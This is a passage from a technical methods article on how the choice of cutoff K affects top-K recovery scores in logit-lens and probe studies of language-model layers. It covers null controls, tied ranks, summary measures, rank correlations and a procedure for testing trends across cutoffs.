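The control score must use the same K as the real score. Suppose a probe gets 40% at K = 1 and 75% at K = 10, while the control gets 5% and 45%. Selectivity, the real score minus the control score, is 35 points at K = 1 and 30 at K = 10. Subtracting the K = 1 control from the K = 10 score would give 70 points, more than twice the correct figure. The random labels should also be as unevenly distributed as the real ones. If every word in the vocabulary is equally likely to be a control label, the probe can't benefit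 from guessing common words, and the control score will be too low.

### Untrained models

Another control is to run the analysis on a model with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people, and a standard analysis of its brain scans found regions that seemed to respond to emotion. The paper ran a similar test on BERT, a language model, with random weights. Using averaged hidden states from 300 film reviews, a simple probe predicted whether a review was positive or negative with better-than-trivial accuracy.

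This is possible because random layers still carry information about the input. Different words produce different hidden states, and a probe can learn which states tend to occur in positive reviews. Comparing trained models with random ones removed some false findings and substantially reduced other effects.

For a top-K score, researchers should train a new probe on the random model and score it at every K used for the real model. This control is less useful for an ordinary logit lens, which has no training step and so can't learn word frequencies. A random output matrix also has no built-in bias toward common words, so the null score will usually be close to K/N. Swapping targets between examples in the trained model is a stricter test because it keeps the model's bias toward common words.

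The result can also depend on the target. If the target is the token the model received at the same position, even a random model may score highly in early layers, because each layer adds its update to the original embedding. A high score there would show that the input is still present, which requires no learning.

### Tied scores

Even a readout that gives every candidate the same score can appear perfect, depending on how the software handles ties. Berrendorf and colleagues found four ways of handling ties in published code.

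| Method | Rank of the target | Rank if all 50,000 candidates tie |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Ahead of everything it ties with | 1 |
| Pessimistic | Behind everything it ties with | 50,000 |
| Non-deterministic | Wherever the sorting program puts it | Anything from 1 to 50,000 |
| Realistic | The average of optimistic and pessimistic | 25,000.5 |

The usual formula for rank, one plus the number of candidates with a higher score, is the optimistic method. When every candidate ties, it gives a recovery score of 100% at K = 1. Berrendorf and colleagues recommend the realistic rank, which is reproducible and does not inflate the score in this way.

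The realistic rank works well for an average rank but less well for a top-K score. With all 50,000 candidates tied, R(K) would be zero up to K = 25,000 and then jump to 100%, while the correct null is K/N throughout. Partial credit solves this. If a candidates score higher than the target and t candidates share its score, including the target itself, then:

credit = (K − a) ÷ t, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1

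This is the chance that the target is in the top K if ties are broken at random. For example, if three candidates are ahead of the target and three others tie with it, the target counts as half a hit at K = 5. When all the candidates tie, the formula gives K/N.

Complete ties are rare, but ties between some tokens can easily occur when a model stores its logits at low precision. In the common bfloat16 format, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so slightly different logits can be rounded to the same value. Krishna breaks ties by token number, which makes the result reproducible. But GPT-2's tokenizer generally gives lower numbers to more common tokens, so this rule may slightly favour common targets. A study should use the same tie-breaking rule for the real score and the null.

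## Checking a trend with measures that have no single cutoff

Researchers can summarise all of a layer's ranks in one number instead of choosing K. Common choices are the mean reciprocal rank, mean log rank and mean rank. Each can be calculated from the curve R(K) but weights the cutoffs differently, so choosing one still means deciding which cutoffs matter most.

### Three summaries of the same curve

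The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 ÷ rank over all targets, and higher is better. The mean log rank is the average of the rank's natural logarithm, and lower is better. Raising e to the power of the mean log rank gives the geometric mean rank, which is easier to interpret because it is on the same scale as the ranks. The mean rank is the ordinary average of the ranks.

In terms of the recovery score, they are:

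mean reciprocal rank = sum over K of R(K) ÷ (K(K + 1))

mean log rank = sum over K of (1 − R(K)) · ln((K + 1) ÷ K)

mean rank = 1 + sum over K of (1 − R(K))

The sums run over every K from 1 up, with R(K) fixed at 1 once K reaches the number of candidates. A single target at rank 3 is enough to check the sums. Its R(K) is 0 at K = 1 and K = 2, and 1 from K = 3 up.

| Summary | From the rank | From R(K) |
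|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal rank | 1/3 | 1/12 + 1/20 + 1/30 + … = (1/3 − 1/4) + (1/4 − 1/5) + … = 1/3 |
| Log rank | ln 3 | ln 2 + ln(3/2) = ln 3 |
| Rank | 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |

The same steps work for any rank, and averaging over targets extends the result to a whole study. The next table shows how much weight each summary gives to each cutoff for a list of 50,000 candidates.

| Cutoffs | Mean reciprocal rank | Mean log rank | Mean rank |
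|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 50% | 6.4% | 0.002% |
| 2 to 10 | 40.9% | 15.8% | 0.02% |
| 11 to 100 | 8.1% | 20.5% | 0.2% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 0.9% | 21.2% | 1.8% |
| Above 1,000 | 0.1% | 36.1% | 98.0% |

The mean reciprocal rank behaves much like a top-K score with a small K, since 91% of its weight is on cutoffs up to 10. Hoyt and colleagues call it a soft version of the top-K score. Moving a target from rank 1 to rank 2 lowers the mean reciprocal rank slightly more than moving it from rank 2 to the bottom of the vocabulary.

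The mean log rank gives the same total weight, ln 2, to each doubling range of cutoffs (K = 1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–15 and so on). The mean rank gives every cutoff equal weight, so the worst-ranked targets dominate it. In the earlier example of four targets at ranks 1, 3, 8 and 40, moving the last one to rank 40,000 barely changes the mean reciprocal rank, from 0.371 to 0.365. The geometric mean rank rises from 5.6 to 31, and the mean rank from 13 to 10,003.

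Some layerwise studies report the mean rank. Gupta and colleagues plotted it for the answer options in several question sets and included zoomed-in versions, probably because very large ranks in some layers hide the differences near the top. Large ranks are less of a problem on short lists. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026), which argues that models commit to an answer at a particular layer, ranks only the four options of a multiple-choice question, so no rank can exceed 4. However, it groups the options by their rank at the final layer. The top group must therefore have an average rank of exactly 1 at that layer, so some of the convergence follows from how the groups are defined.

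For a full vocabulary, the mean log rank is usually the best single summary of a trend across layers. Hoyt and colleagues similarly describe the geometric mean, for database completion, as the best compromise between a summary that gives more weight to the top ranks and one that gives more weight to the bottom.

### When the summaries must agree

If one layer's curve is never below another's, that layer scores at least as high on all three summaries. If the curves cross, the summaries may rank the layers differently. The three invented layers from the discussion of dominance show both cases.

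| Layer | Ranks | Mean reciprocal rank | Geometric mean rank | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 3, 8, 40 | 0.371 | 5.6 | 13 |
| Y | 2, 5, 9, 60 | 0.207 | 8.6 | 19 |
| Z | 2, 4, 5, 6 | 0.279 | 3.9 | 4.25 |

X ties with Y at some cutoffs and scores higher at the rest, and it beats Y on every summary. The curves for X and Z cross, and X does better on mean reciprocal rank while Z does better on the other two summaries. A disagreement like this is possible only when the curves cross.

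Even when all three summaries favor the same layer, that layer may not score higher at every K. A layer with ranks 1, 1, 1 and 10 beats one with ranks 2, 2, 2 and 9 on all three summaries, but at K = 9 the first scores 75% and the second 100%. The summaries are a quick check, but only the full curves can show that the ordering of layers holds at every K.

These summaries also need a null value. Each is a weighted sum of R(K) scores, so its null value is the same weighted sum of the null scores. Researchers who have swapped targets between examples can calculate it from the swapped ranks without further experiments.

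A summary measure can sometimes be estimated from published scores. In DeepSeek's one-fact addition, the retrieved number ranked first in 66.0% of cases with 10 dots of filler and 40.6% with 100 dots, while the score at K = 10 stayed near 96%. The mean reciprocal rank must therefore be between 0.69 and 0.81 with 10 dots and between 0.46 and 0.69 with 100 dots, depending on where the remaining targets rank. It almost certainly falls as the filler gets longer, as R(1) does.

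We can't calculate the mean rank in the same way. About 4% of the targets rank below 10th, and the researchers kept only the top 50 tokens, so some targets may have no recorded rank. Those few missing ranks could be large enough to outweigh all the others in the mean. They hardly affect the mean reciprocal rank, because each can add at most 1/51 to the sum before averaging.

### Using probabilities instead of ranks

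Ranks don't show how much probability the readout gives the target. Surprisal measures this as −ln p, where p is that probability, and its average over targets is the cross-entropy. Lower surprisal is better, and the measure has no cutoff. A probability of 50% gives a surprisal of 0.69, and 1% gives 4.6.

Surprisal can reveal changes that happen after the target token ranks first. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) applied the logit lens to GPT-2 and found that the correct next token typically forms around the middle layers and that later layers raise its probability. In one example, the correct word ranked first from an early layer onwards, and its probability approached 100%. Every top-K score would be flat over those layers, while surprisal would keep falling. *LLM Microscope* (2025), which tests whether internal signals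 can predict if an answer is correct, records the rank and surprisal of the generated token at each layer.

However, surprisal also depends on how confident the readout is in general. Suppose four candidates have logits 4, 3, 0 and 0, and the target ranks first in half the cases and second in the other half. The cross-entropy is 0.84. If another layer has the same rankings but every logit is twice as large, its cross-entropy is 1.13. R(K) is the same for both layers at every K, but the second layer looks worse because it is more confident when it is wrong.

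Temperature scaling multiplies or divides all logits by one positive number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that this changes confidence but preserves the ranking. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tested the effect on models that judged whether one variable directly causes another. Changing the temperature left a ranking-based score nearly unchanged but affected calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Gemma-31B was overconfident, and its calibration improved at higher temperatures, while Qwen2.5-72B was already well calibrated.

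Layers can differ in the same way, so a cross-entropy curve may partly reflect changes in confidence. One remedy is to fit a separate temperature for each layer on held-out examples before comparing the layers. But one temperature per layer may not be enough if the readout is overconfident about only some kinds of target.

### Accuracy and cross-entropy on the same probes

Rizwan and colleagues plotted top-1 accuracy and cross-entropy for probes that predict the input token at each layer. They trained the probes on Wikipedia text for Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models and for two text-embedding models.

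Accuracy and cross-entropy get better and worse in roughly the same layers. In the earliest layers, accuracy is high and cross-entropy is low. Both then get worse, and cross-entropy peaks around the middle of the network. They partly recover in later layers and get worse again near the end.

Differences in confidence are unlikely to explain this valley, because each layer's probe learns its own scale for the logits. The scale is necessary because the probe scores tokens by cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1. Without rescaling, softmax over Llama's 128,256 tokens could not give any token a probability above about 0.006%. The learned scale has an upper limit, so it may not remove every difference in confidence between layers.

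The agreement between accuracy and cross-entropy is good evidence that the valley is not just an effect of counting first places. However, both measures come from the same probes, and a layer where training went badly would score poorly on both. They also don't show how the score changes at K = 5. If the right token usually drops to second or third place in the middle layers, accuracy would fall and cross-entropy would rise, but the top-5 score would hardly change. The mean log rank would show how far the token drops.

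A second experiment in the same paper shows that a probability measure can be stable when a top-K score is not. Rizwan and colleagues edited single facts in a model and tested how much the edits changed the model's answers to unrelated prompts, some of which shared wording with the edited fact. They compared the output before and after each edit over the top 20 tokens, then over the top 50.

| Measure | K | Similar wording | Different wording |
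|---|---|---|---|
| Share of probability moved | 20 | 56.1% | 49.3% |
| Share of probability moved | 50 | 56.5% | 49.9% |
| Prompts with an edited answer in the top K | 20 | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Prompts with an edited answer in the top K | 50 | 8.5% | 4.3% |

They conclude that the effect is stable across K. This is true of the share of probability moved, where the gap is about seven points at both cutoffs, but not of the top-K scores in the last two rows, where the gap grows from 0.2 to 4.2 points. Researchers who reported only the top-20 count could easily have concluded that wording makes no difference.

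### The dispute over sudden jumps in ability

Researchers have argued for years over whether a thresholded score can make gradual progress look sudden. The dispute concerns emergent abilities, which seem absent in small language models and appear abruptly in larger ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition, where accuracy was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion.

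*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many sudden jumps in model ability come from the metric. If all five tokens of an answer must be right, a model that gets each token right 50% of the time scores about 3%. At 80% per token it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. Steady progress on single tokens therefore looks like a late surge. A recovery score that requires every token of a name to be in the top K has the same effect.

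"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. On longer answers, accuracy jumped as the models got larger, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by the number of wrong tokens. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. The paper also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, and found that over 92% of its claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, both all-or-nothing.

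In their closest parallel to a top-K score, they trained small networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly with size. But when they counted only the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the count rose sharply at a particular size for some cutoffs. A recovery score is the same kind of count, with "rank no worse than K" in place of "error below the cutoff".

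Berti and colleagues dispute parts of this evidence. If the correct sum is 9724 and the model writes 2724, counting wrong tokens records one small mistake, although the answer is off by 7,000. They also object that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the results with more test questions on a logarithmic axis, which can make a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look smooth. Schaeffer and colleagues say their results don't rule out genuine emergent abilities.

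In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found turning points that did not depend on an all-or-nothing score. They trained more than 30 models on the same data and compared them by training loss (the cross-entropy on training text) rather than size. On four of their twelve test sets, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed. For two of these, MMLU and C-Eval, the turning point remained when they repeated the analysis with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score, which is based on squared errors in the predicted probabilities.

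The Brier score improved before that point, but Du and colleagues explain why this was not learning. On four-option questions, a model that always assigns 100% to A has a Brier score of 1.5. One that always assigns 25% to each option has a better score, 0.75, though it doesn't use the question either. Continuous measures therefore need a null as well. In a hidden state, the surprisal of a target such as 76 could fall because the readout shifts probability from words to numbers in general, without favouring 76 over any other number.

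Du and colleagues found a bend, with a flat stretch followed by a gradual climb. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, provide stronger evidence of real discontinuities. They trained small models on addition 200 times at each size, changing only the random seed, and tested them on longer sums than those in training. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, failures and successes. As size increased, the share of successes grew gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

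The clusters remained under a continuous score based on the worst loss on any token in the answer. They also appeared when Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and output matrix of a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with 80 different seeds and retrained it on a mixture of news and 10% MMLU questions. One group of models ended near 0% on MMLU and the other at about 25% or above. The loss also formed two clusters, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). Random guessing gives 25%, so the groups differ mainly in whether the models learned the answer format.

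A jump can be real or an artefact of the threshold. The studies disagree partly because Schaeffer and colleagues rescored fixed outputs, while Zhao and colleagues compared many training runs of the same model.

### Sudden and gradual onsets across layers

The same reasoning applies when a recovery score rises steeply between two layers. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that a thresholded score can jump even when the underlying quantity changes only in small steps. The log-rank model gives an example with the two invented models below, whose ranks are tightly grouped at each layer (s = 0.1).

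| Layer | Gradual model: geometric mean rank | R(5) | Sudden model: geometric mean rank | R(5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 0% | 1,000 | 0% |
| 12 | 10 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0% |
| 14 | 3.2 | 97.7% | 3.2 | 97.7% |
| 16 | 1 | 100% | 3.2 | 97.7% |

At K = 5 the two models look almost identical. The geometric mean rank distinguishes them because it improves by the same factor at every step in the gradual model but 300-fold at once in the sudden model. Sweeping K would also distinguish them, since the onset moves with K only in the gradual model.

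*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends replacing an all-or-nothing score with a continuous one before claiming a sudden change. This is sensible, but a smooth average doesn't prove that the change is gradual for each target. Suppose every target jumps from rank 10,000 to rank 1 in a single layer, but different targets jump at different layers. The geometric mean rank would decline smoothly. When half the targets had jumped, it would be 100, a rank that no target has.

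In that case the recovery score is the clearer measure. At the halfway point it is 50% at every K from 1 to 9,999, which is the share of targets that have jumped. A histogram of log ranks at each layer would show two clusters, as Zhao and colleagues found across training runs. If all the targets were improving gradually together, the histogram would show a single cluster moving towards rank 1.

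## How the cutoff changes the ranking of models and methods

With two models, changing the cutoff either reverses their order or leaves it unchanged. With ten models there are 45 pairs, and some may swap while others don't. A rank correlation measures how well the orderings at two cutoffs agree, from 1 when they are identical to −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other.

### Kendall's tau and Spearman's correlation

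Kendall's tau compares the orderings pair by pair:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) ÷ (all pairs)

Spearman's correlation depends on how far each model moves. If d is the difference between a model's places in the two orderings, and n is the number of models, then without ties:

Spearman = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Suppose four models rank in the order A, B, C, D at K = 1. The table gives both measures for some possible orders at K = 10.

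| Order at K = 10 | Pairs reversed | Tau | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0 of 6 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C, B, D | 1 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| B, A, C, D | 1 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| B, A, D, C | 2 of 6 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| A, D, B, C | 2 of 6 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| D, C, B, A | 6 of 6 | −1 | −1 |

Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of four lowers tau from 1 to 0.67 because one of the six pairs changes order. Spearman's correlation is lower for A, D, B, C than for B, A, D, C because D moves two places and the formula squares the number of places each item moves.

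Tau is easier to interpret because (1 − tau) ÷ 2 is the share of pairs that reverse. A pair reverses when its curves cross an odd number of times between the cutoffs, and the crossing formula estimates where they cross. Among the four pedestrian-matching methods discussed earlier, the leader at K = 1 drops to third at K = 5, which gives a tau of only 0.33.

Both measures give the orders A, C, B, D and B, A, C, D the same value, although only the second has a new winner. Neither reflects the size of the gaps, so tau for Kimi and DeepSeek is 1 across all the published cutoffs even though Kimi's lead in points halves. Including obviously weak models also raises tau. If six models that always finish last, in the same order, are added to the four above, a single swap lowers tau only to 0.96.

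### A lead that held at three cutoffs

The *Future Lens* study is a good example of a stable comparison. Pal and colleagues tried to read, from a single hidden state, the token that GPT-J would produce two steps later. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York", so the aim is to read "York" from the hidden state at "in". Their best method inserts that hidden state into a run of GPT-J on a short trained prompt and lets the model continue. The alternatives included linear probes and the same procedure with ordinary, untrained prompts.

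The paper reports that the trained prompt beat the best alternative by 24.8%, 25.3% and 25.1% at k = 1, 5 and 10. These figures must be percentage points. For lowercase words with a leading space, for instance, the trained prompt was right 51.9% of the time at layer 14, and the better linear probe 26.4%. A relative improvement of 24.8% over the probe would give a score of only about 33%.

The size of the trained prompt's lead doesn't by itself explain why it lasted, since *KoRe* led by 45 points at k = 1 and was behind at k = 10. The trained prompt also did best on surprisal, which has no cutoff, and that is a better reason to trust its lead. It lost to the linear probes on one group, uppercase tokens without a leading space, where it scored 23.3% and they scored 29.2%. Only about 24 of the 1,000 test tokens are in that group, so the difference is one or two tokens.

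However, this sweep differs from a sweep of R(K), because the k tokens come from GPT-J's output and only the readout's top token is checked against them. If that token is "Jersey" and GPT-J ranks "Jersey" third, the readout fails at k = 1 and succeeds at k = 5. If the readout ranks "York" second, behind a word GPT-J would never produce, it fails at every k. A larger k therefore accepts more of GPT-J's tokens, but the readout's second choice never counts. The stable lead is good evidence that the trained prompt produces better top tokens, but the order of the methods could still change if the study searched for GPT-J's token in each readout's top five.

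### When ties look like instability

Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026) varied k from 5 to 20 in *Dataset Scarcity Limits Robust Evaluation of Multilingual Embedding Models*, a study of embedding models on Slavic languages. These models turn a text into a vector so that software can compare texts by meaning. The researchers used public leaderboard results for eight kinds of task to test which models stay near the top when the datasets or the rule for combining scores change.

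Their top-k consistency score measures how steadily a model stays among the leaders, not whether a readout recovers a target. In each ranking, a model at rank r receives:

credit = (k − r + 1) ÷ k, or 0 if r is greater than k

First place earns a credit of 1 and k-th place earns 1/k. The score is the average credit over all rankings. It is closely related to R(K), because it equals the share of rankings in which the model places within the cutoff, averaged over every cutoff from 1 to k.

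The main analysis used k = 10. The next table compares the other values of k with k = 10, averaged over 58 combinations of task and language. The last column is a calculation for a single ranking of 20 models in which only the number of ties can change.

| k | Mean change in score | Mean Spearman correlation with k = 10 | Correlation from ties alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.117 | 0.820 | 0.813 |
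| 8 | 0.047 | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| 12 | 0.047 | 0.966 | 0.967 |
| 15 | 0.117 | 0.942 | 0.943 |
| 20 | 0.234 | 0.932 | 0.936 |

The scores change more as k moves further from 10, and the correlation drops to 0.82 at k = 5. Gjorgjevikj and colleagues interpret that drop to mean that the model ordering is more sensitive to a strict cutoff. But the last two columns are almost the same, so ties could account for nearly all of the drop.

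In 41 of the 58 combinations, the score comes from a single ranking. Changing k can then only change how many models tie at zero; it can't put a lower-ranked model ahead of a higher-ranked one. Of the 20 models, 15 get no credit at k = 5 and 10 get none at k = 10. The extra ties at k = 5 lower the Spearman correlation between the two cutoffs, even though the rankings don't conflict.

Real reversals are possible when the score averages several rankings. Suppose one model finishes 1st and 15th in two rankings and another finishes 6th in both. The first model leads at k = 5, with a score of 0.5 against 0, but the second leads at k = 20, with 0.75 against 0.65. The scores of two layers with different spreads can cross in the same way.

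Ties can cause the same confusion in a layerwise study. At K = 1, a dozen early layers may all score 0%, and at K = 20 their scores may differ slightly. The correlation between the two orderings falls, although no layer has overtaken another. Counting the pairs of layers whose order reverses avoids this problem.

### Search engines at shallow and deep cutoffs

Search engine researchers have compared far more systems at once. *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on Metric Stability* (Webber, Moffat and Zobel, 2010) reanalysed 129 entries to TREC 8, an evaluation campaign in which each system answered the same 50 queries. The study used five metrics to score every system on both its top 10 and its top 1,000 results.

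| Metric | What it rewards | Tau between 10 and 1,000 | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of all relevant results that the list contains | 0.68 | 16% |
| Precision | Share of the list that is relevant | 0.74 | 13% |
| Rank-biased precision | Relevant results, with steadily less credit further down | 0.79 | 10.5% |
| nDCG | Relevant results, with credit falling steeply at first and then slowly | 0.81 | 9.5% |
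| Average precision | Precision averaged over the places of the relevant results | 0.86 | 7% |

The 129 systems form 8,256 pairs, and precision at 10 and precision at 1,000 ranked more than 1,000 of those pairs differently. Different metrics at the same depth agreed better, with an average tau of 0.91 at depth 10 and 0.86 at depth 1,000. On this evidence, the choice of cutoff affected the ranking more than the choice of metric did.

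Recall is the most similar of the five metrics to a recovery score, and it changed the most. Some of that change came from the relevance judgements rather than the cutoff. Human assessors had judged more results for the deep evaluation than for the shallow one, which alters the number of known relevant results that recall divides by. The cutoffs also span a much wider range than the 1 to 20 usual in interpretability. The figures are therefore evidence that large reorderings can happen, but a less reliable guide to how large they will be in hidden states.

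Rankings of recommender systems seem to be more stable. In offline tests with cutoffs from 5 to 100, the order of the algorithms under a given metric changed little. Such tests often include very weak baselines, such as random recommendations, which may explain part of this stability.

### Which cutoffs separate systems reliably

Two orderings can also differ because of sampling error. *Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability* (Buckley and Voorhees, 2000) showed that precision over the top 30 search results had about twice the average error rate of average precision. Buckley and Voorhees advised anyone using precision at 10 to test many more than 50 queries, or to require a very large difference before concluding that one system is better.

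Sampling alone can change a ranking, even when the cutoff stays the same. Zhou, Moschitti and Class (2026), in *Rank-Deviation Quality*, ranked 12 systems on 5,000 searches for places, then repeated the ranking on random subsets. With the cutoff fixed at 5, their own metric needed 200 queries to reach an average tau of 0.8 with its full ordering, and the best established metric needed 250. At a tau of 0.8, about one pair in ten is still in a different order from the full ranking. Chance could therefore swap a few close pairs in a recovery study of that size.

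Webber and colleagues measured reliability as discriminative power, the share of system pairs with a statistically significant difference. This share generally rose with depth; for recall, it went from 60.3% at depth 10 to 67.6% at depth 100 when assessors had judged results to the same depth. A deeper cutoff includes more relevant results per query, so each query supplies more information.

That reason does not apply when each case has one target, because a larger K adds no further targets to find. Once both models are near 100%, their scores can differ only slightly. To see the effect in the log-rank model, suppose two models have the same spread (s = 0.5), median ranks of 10 and about 16 (m = 1.0 and 1.2), and 200 independent targets each.

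| Cutoff K | Better model | Weaker model | Gap in points | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 50.0% | 34.5% | 15.5 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 97.7% | 94.5% | 3.2 | 1.7 |

The better model scores higher at every cutoff, but the difference is clearly significant only at K = 10. A significant difference at K = 10 but not at K = 1 or K = 100 therefore does not show that the ranking depends on K.

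The number of targets also affects how far a warning in *A Meta-Evaluation of C/W/L/A Metrics* (Chen and Sakai, 2023) applies to probe scores. The paper tested many ways of scoring a list of search results on two collections of queries. Scoring a list only by its best result usually did poorly, both at ranking systems consistently across separate sets of queries and at finding significant differences. A top-10 hit score is similar, because nothing after the first success affects it. But a search query can have over a hundred relevant results, nearly all of which the best-result score leaves out. With one target per case, there are no others to leave out, and recall, precision and the hit score all rank the models identically.

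Reliability is also not enough to make a metric good. Webber and colleagues point out that a metric that ranked systems by name would be perfectly consistent but would measure nothing useful.

### Whether a larger cutoff is a better one

Search researchers can ask users to judge whether a metric measures something useful. Sirotkin (2012), in *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics*, showed people two result lists for the same query, one in Yahoo's original order and one with the top 50 results shuffled. He then checked how often each metric gave a higher score to the list that the person preferred.

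As the cutoff rose from 1 to 10, most of the metrics improved at first, levelled off and then got worse, rather than improving steadily as expected. nDCG began to decline after a cutoff of 5 when lower ranks received full credit. With its usual reduction in credit for lower ranks, it didn't decline until about 8, and with a much steeper reduction it didn't decline at all. The study had only 42 queries, so the exact turning points are uncertain.

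Part of his explanation applies directly to hidden states. Suppose a query has one correct result, which is first in one list and tenth in another. People will presumably prefer the list that has it first, but precision at 10 gives both lists the same score, as R(10) would.

The other part depends on the search engine. Below rank 5, the original and shuffled lists contained results of about equal quality, so a deeper cutoff mostly added noise. This need not be true of a readout, where ranks 6 to 20 may contain many of the targets.

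The study also doesn't show that small cutoffs are always best. Mean reciprocal rank, which puts most of its weight on the first few places, performed worst among the metrics based on relevance ratings. Sirotkin attributes this to the metric counting only the first relevant result, which discards a lot of information when a query has many. Only two of his 42 queries were of the kind that usually has a single right answer, so the result provides little evidence about the metric's value in a one-target study.

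Users don't read the list decoded from a hidden state, so their preferences can't show which K is right. The closest substitute is to remove a word from each layer's hidden states, measure how much the model's accuracy drops, and check which K gives recovery scores that best match the drops across layers. There may be no K that matches well. At K = 5, word recovery scores matched the drops poorly in Llama's late layers.

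## A procedure for testing a trend or ranking across cutoffs

Researchers who keep the rank of every target can compute the recovery score at any K without running the model again. The procedure below uses those ranks to test whether a claim about layers, models or conditions holds over a reasonable range of cutoffs.

1. Save the rank of every target at every layer, together with its probability, the number of candidates tied with it and the prompt it came from. Do the same for a null, such as targets swapped between prompts. A study with 1,000 targets and 42 layers needs only 42,000 ranks for each. A saved top-50 list is not enough, because it gives no rank for a target outside the list.
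2. Write down the claim and the range of K before looking at the results.
3. Compute R(K) at K = 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50. Each cutoff is 2 or 2.5 times the one before, so the sweep covers a wide range of ranks in a few steps. The six cutoffs from 1 to 6 would miss any change beyond rank 6.
4. Plot R(K) against K for each layer, with K on a logarithmic axis, and add the null score for the same layer and K.
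5. Look for crossings at every whole number in the range. Two curves could cross twice between 20 and 50, and the six cutoffs alone would not reveal it.
6. For a claim about depth, record the onset layer at each K and how many layers it moves. Then compare the order of the layers at different cutoffs with Kendall's tau, or count the pairs of layers that reverse.
7. Estimate the uncertainty of each gap by resampling whole prompts, not single tokens.
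8. Repeat the comparison with a measure that has no single cutoff, such as the mean log rank.

The evidence needed depends on how the claim in step 2 is worded. If the claim is that layer 12 beats layer 8 at every K from 1 to 20, one significant win proves little. A claim that layer 12 wins for at least one K is much easier to satisfy by chance, because each extra cutoff is another opportunity for it to win.

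*evalci* (2026) describes a software library for language-model comparisons, which applies standard corrections for this problem to every comparison in a study, including those a user might prefer to leave out. One such correction, Holm's procedure, requires the smallest of six p-values to be below 0.05 ÷ 6, or about 0.008, the next smallest to be below 0.05 ÷ 5, and so on. A claim that two layers' curves cross is supported only if one layer clearly leads at one cutoff and the other clearly leads at a different cutoff.

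### Ten targets at two layers

In this invented example, a study measures the ranks of ten targets at two layers.

| Layer | Ranks of the ten targets, best first |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 40, 60, 90, 200, 500, 900 |
| 12 | 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 6, 7, 9, 12, 30 |

The recovery scores follow directly. The last column is layer 12's score minus layer 8's.

| Cutoff K | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Gap in points |
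|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0% | −30 |
| 2 | 40% | 10% | −30 |
| 5 | 40% | 50% | +10 |
| 10 | 40% | 80% | +40 |
| 20 | 40% | 90% | +50 |
| 50 | 50% | 100% | +50 |

The curves cross between K = 3, where layer 8 leads 40% to 30%, and K = 4, where layer 12 leads 50% to 40%. Layer 8 ranks a few targets first or second and the rest far down, so its score stays at 40% for every K from 2 to 39. Layer 12 never ranks a target first, but it ranks most of them near the top.

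Reporting only K = 1 or only K = 20 would be misleading, so a report should give both results. Layer 8 ranks 30% of the targets first and 40% in its top 20, while layer 12 ranks none first but 90% in its top 20.

The onset also depends on K. If the study measures only these two layers and defines onset as the first layer to reach a score of 50%, there is no onset at K = 1 or K = 2. The onset is layer 12 at K = 5, 10 and 20, and layer 8 at K = 50.

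Which layer is better depends on the measure, even among measures that don't use a single cutoff. Layer 8 has the better mean reciprocal rank (0.356 against 0.220), but layer 12 has the better geometric mean rank (5.7 against 22.9) and mean rank (8 against 179.5).

In a real study, ten targets would be too few to establish the crossing. At K = 1, three targets are hits only at layer 8 and none are hits only at layer 12. If neither layer were better, all three would favour the same layer a quarter of the time. At K = 20, the strongest possible evidence for layer 12 would be five targets that are hits only at layer 12 and none that are hits only at layer 8. Even then, all five would favour the same layer about 6% of the time by chance. With 100 independent targets in the same proportions, both leads would exceed six standard errors.

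### Choosing the range of K

Yang and colleagues describe their K = 5 as "a balance between strictness and robustness". This sensible aim would justify K = 3 or K = 10 equally well. Some features of a study put firmer limits on K.

The lower limit on K depends on how many targets share a list and how many acceptable spellings each one has. When two numbers must both be in the top K, as in two-fact addition, K = 1 guarantees a score of zero. If each number has two tokens, one with a leading space and one without, the unwanted versions could take two more places, so K must be at least 4 to fit all four tokens. The "Paris" list is more extreme, with six spellings of one answer in the top ten.

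Another solution is to accept all spellings of the target and use the best rank among them. This makes small cutoffs more meaningful, but it gives a target with six spellings six chances to appear. The null should use the same rule, with swapped targets that have about as many spellings as the real ones.

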